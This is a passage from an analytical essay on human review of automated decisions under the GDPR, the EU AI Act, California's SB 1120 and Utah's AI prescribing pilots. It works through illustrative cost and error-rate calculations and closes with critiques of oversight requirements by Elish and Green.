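When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, Article 22 gives the person affected the right to human intervention and to contest the result. That person, rather than a rule based on predicted probabilities, then chooses whether the case is reviewed. This can work well when loan applicants know something the lender doesn't, such as that a recorded debt belongs to someone else. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 300 of whom would have repaid. If half of those 300 ask for a review, and so do a tenth of the other 700, the lender has 220 cases to review, and 68% of them are wrongful refusals, compared with 30% in a random sample of refusals. The lender would still miss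 the other 150 people it had wrongly refused, including any who didn't know they could ask.

### Exemptions for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. As adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

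- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- look for patterns or departures from patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files

The Act's exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their health, finances or performance at work. Software that copies job applicants' qualifications into a table might be exempt, but software that predicts which applicant would do the job best would not be, even if a manager made the hiring decision.

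The hard cases are in between. Suppose software summarises each job application in five lines, and the manager reads only the summaries. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best work can settle the outcome, even if the developer calls the summarising preparation. Whether the software materially influences the decision depends partly on whether managers open the full applications, which the developer may not know. SCHUFA faces the same difficulty with its lenders.

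The list also treats similar predictions differently. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The bank's fraud model therefore doesn't count as high-risk credit scoring, although a wrongful refusal can leave a traveller stranded.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to check every output.

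The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most such uses, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when the same resemblances always mislead both.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2028. The law firm Garrigues notes that the amendments also changed some of the high-risk rules themselves, so organisations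 should work from the amended text. Until December 2027, people harmed by an automated credit score will have to rely mainly on Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

### Why insurers may automate approvals but not denials

California's SB 1120 applies different rules to a health insurer's approvals and denials. When a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a treatment, the insurer may check whether the treatment is medically necessary. According to DLA Piper's (2024) summary of the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed clinician may determine whether care is necessary. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so insurers may be able to automate them. An insurer that does so can argue that it agreed to pay without determining whether the care was necessary.

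An earlier draft required physicians to supervise AI-based decisions that approve care as well as those that modify or deny it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that draft.

The payoffs explain why denials need more protection. Suppose paying for an unnecessary treatment wastes $2,000, while denying a necessary one does $18,000 of harm, mostly to the patient. A clinician can always tell which is which, at a cost of $150 per request. By the same calculation as for the bank's review band, the best policy depends on the probability that the treatment is necessary:

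| Losses that count | Deny automatically | Send to a clinician | Approve automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 92.5% | Above 92.5% |
| Only the insurer's, if a wrongful denial costs it $1,000 | Below 15% | 15% to 92.5% | Above 92.5% |

An insurer that counts only its own losses will automatically deny a request with a 14% chance of being necessary, because it bears only $140 of the $2,520 expected loss. The law prevents this by requiring a clinician to review a request before the insurer denies it. Some of these reviews aren't worth their cost because the request has almost no chance of being necessary, but each wastes at most $150. Requiring a clinician to check every approval too would waste money on the clearest cases, since automatically approving a request with a 97% chance of being necessary has an expected loss of only $60.

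The asymmetry is weaker for treatments that can hurt people. If an unnecessary operation would do $8,000 of harm on top of the $2,000 it wastes, the insurer should approve automatically only above 98.5%. SB 1120 does not distinguish these treatments from others.

Automating approvals can also affect denials. If software approves all the clear cases, a clinician knows before opening a file that the software did not approve it, and may take this as a reason to deny it. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) refers to the software as "decision support tools", but this label fits only if clinicians reach their own conclusions. An insurer could test whether they do by mixing some requests that the software would have approved into the clinicians' files and counting how many of these they deny.

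### Utah's three stages of review

In October 2026, Utah began testing how far a medical service can reduce review over time. It is letting Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. That fee would cover about two minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour, so the company has a strong reason to want fewer reviews.

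The AI analyses the patient's medical information and photographs of their face, then chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. The list settles many of the payoffs in advance, so the AI mainly has to predict which treatment will suit the patient.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how common serious mistakes could still be, at 95% confidence, if physicians found none:

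| Patients | When a physician reviews | Possible rate of serious mistakes if physicians find none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Before each prescription goes out | 3% |
| 500 | Afterwards, every day | 0.6% |
| The rest of the year-long pilot | Afterwards, a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, which suggests up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients. The state needs to know how serious each disagreement was, as well as how many there were. If a physician spots a suspicious mole that the AI treated as acne, that is a reason to delay the second stage, but a physician's preference for a slightly different cream is not.

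Once physicians review prescriptions only after they are issued, a mistake can reach the patient before it is caught. Before allowing this, Utah should have evidence that correcting a mistake the next day would still prevent most of the harm. That is plausible for a cream that irritates the skin, but less so for a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The AI would therefore have to be very reliable at ruling out pregnant patients before prescribing such a drug.

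Before moving to a weekly sample, the company needs evidence about smaller groups of patients. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, for example. If 30 of the first 600 patients have dark skin and physicians find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate of serious mistakes for that group could still be almost 10%. The company could keep reviewing every prescription for such a group for longer while sampling the rest.

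A small sample also takes time to reveal a change in the rate of mistakes. Suppose a software update raises the rate from 1% to 5%. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would still have a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. The company should therefore return to reviewing every case for a while after a major update. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has a similar concern about Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports her warning that companies may make large changes to a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

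### What the earlier pilot found

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Results from five months in which a physician still reviewed every case give some idea of what would happen with less review. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary.

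If physicians reviewed only the referrals, they would see 28 requests instead of 100. About six or seven patients would have their prescriptions renewed without information a physician would have wanted, and about nine of the referrals would be unnecessary. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the missing information would have changed the prescription and how much harm the wrong prescription would do. About three months into the pilot, an update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no disagreement so far carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

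The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that patients did equally well. Clinicians and the AI could miss the same problems, and clinicians who see a recommendation first may be more likely to agree with it. To compare outcomes, Utah would have to follow patients over time, along with a similar group who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

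Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promised that the AI would have to show "consistent safety" in each phase before review was relaxed. The letter gave no error rate that would count as safe. Choosing one is a judgement about payoffs, and it would be better to choose before the results come in, when nobody knows which figure would let the pilot continue.

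*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, objects that renewals often require "individualized judgment" about whether a patient's condition has changed, side effects have appeared or laboratory work is overdue. In the economists' terms, these are mostly questions of fact. How well the AI answers them might depend on whether it has the right test results, so the objection is strongest as an argument for better information.

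It is also unclear whether a state alone can permit AI prescribing. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who have little control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that these people protect the technology and its makers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of her cases, early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although a misleading indicator light had contributed to them.

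Reviewers in Utah could end up in this position. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still be the listed prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides independently, so the physician's name would be on prescriptions that no physician had seen in advance. Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI creates, but Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet worked out whether a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs.

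Utah's contract with Nolla puts more of the responsibility on the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. This is sensible because the company can change the software and a reviewing physician can't. Suppose a fault causes 20 wrong prescriptions a year, each doing $3,000 of harm, and costs $25,000 to fix. A company that pays for the harm saves $35,000 in the first year by fixing the fault. If the physicians' insurers pay instead, the company has no direct financial reason to fix it.

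### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency may point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm works or that it should be making such predictions. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

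Much of the evidence on overrides supports Green. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could override the algorithm in any case, and most of them made its results worse. Every case would have satisfied a rule requiring a judge to make the final decision. Utah's pilots only partly meet Green's demand, because they test the AI before relaxing review but don't test the reviewers. A 91% agreement rate doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the physicians approved.

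But Green's criticism is mainly about whether reviewers improve decisions, and there are other reasons to have an accountable person. Somebody has to authorise the action, and somebody must have the power to stop a system that is going wrong. Anyone harmed by a decision should also be able to get reasons from somebody who can change it.

Most of these reasons don't require anyone to read every case. Nolla can accept liability for prescriptions that no physician has checked, and Utah's officials can cancel the pilot without reviewing any patient's case.

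Denials are different, because an insurer can't give a patient honest reasons for refusing treatment without considering that patient's case. SB 1120 requires the decision to take account of the patient's own medical records. Even if a clinician were no more accurate than the software, the patient could question the clinician, who could reconsider if the records turned out to be wrong. But a clinician who hasn't read the records can still write a plausible explanation for any result the software produces, so an insurer should check whether its clinicians open the records and how often they change a denial when a patient challenges it.
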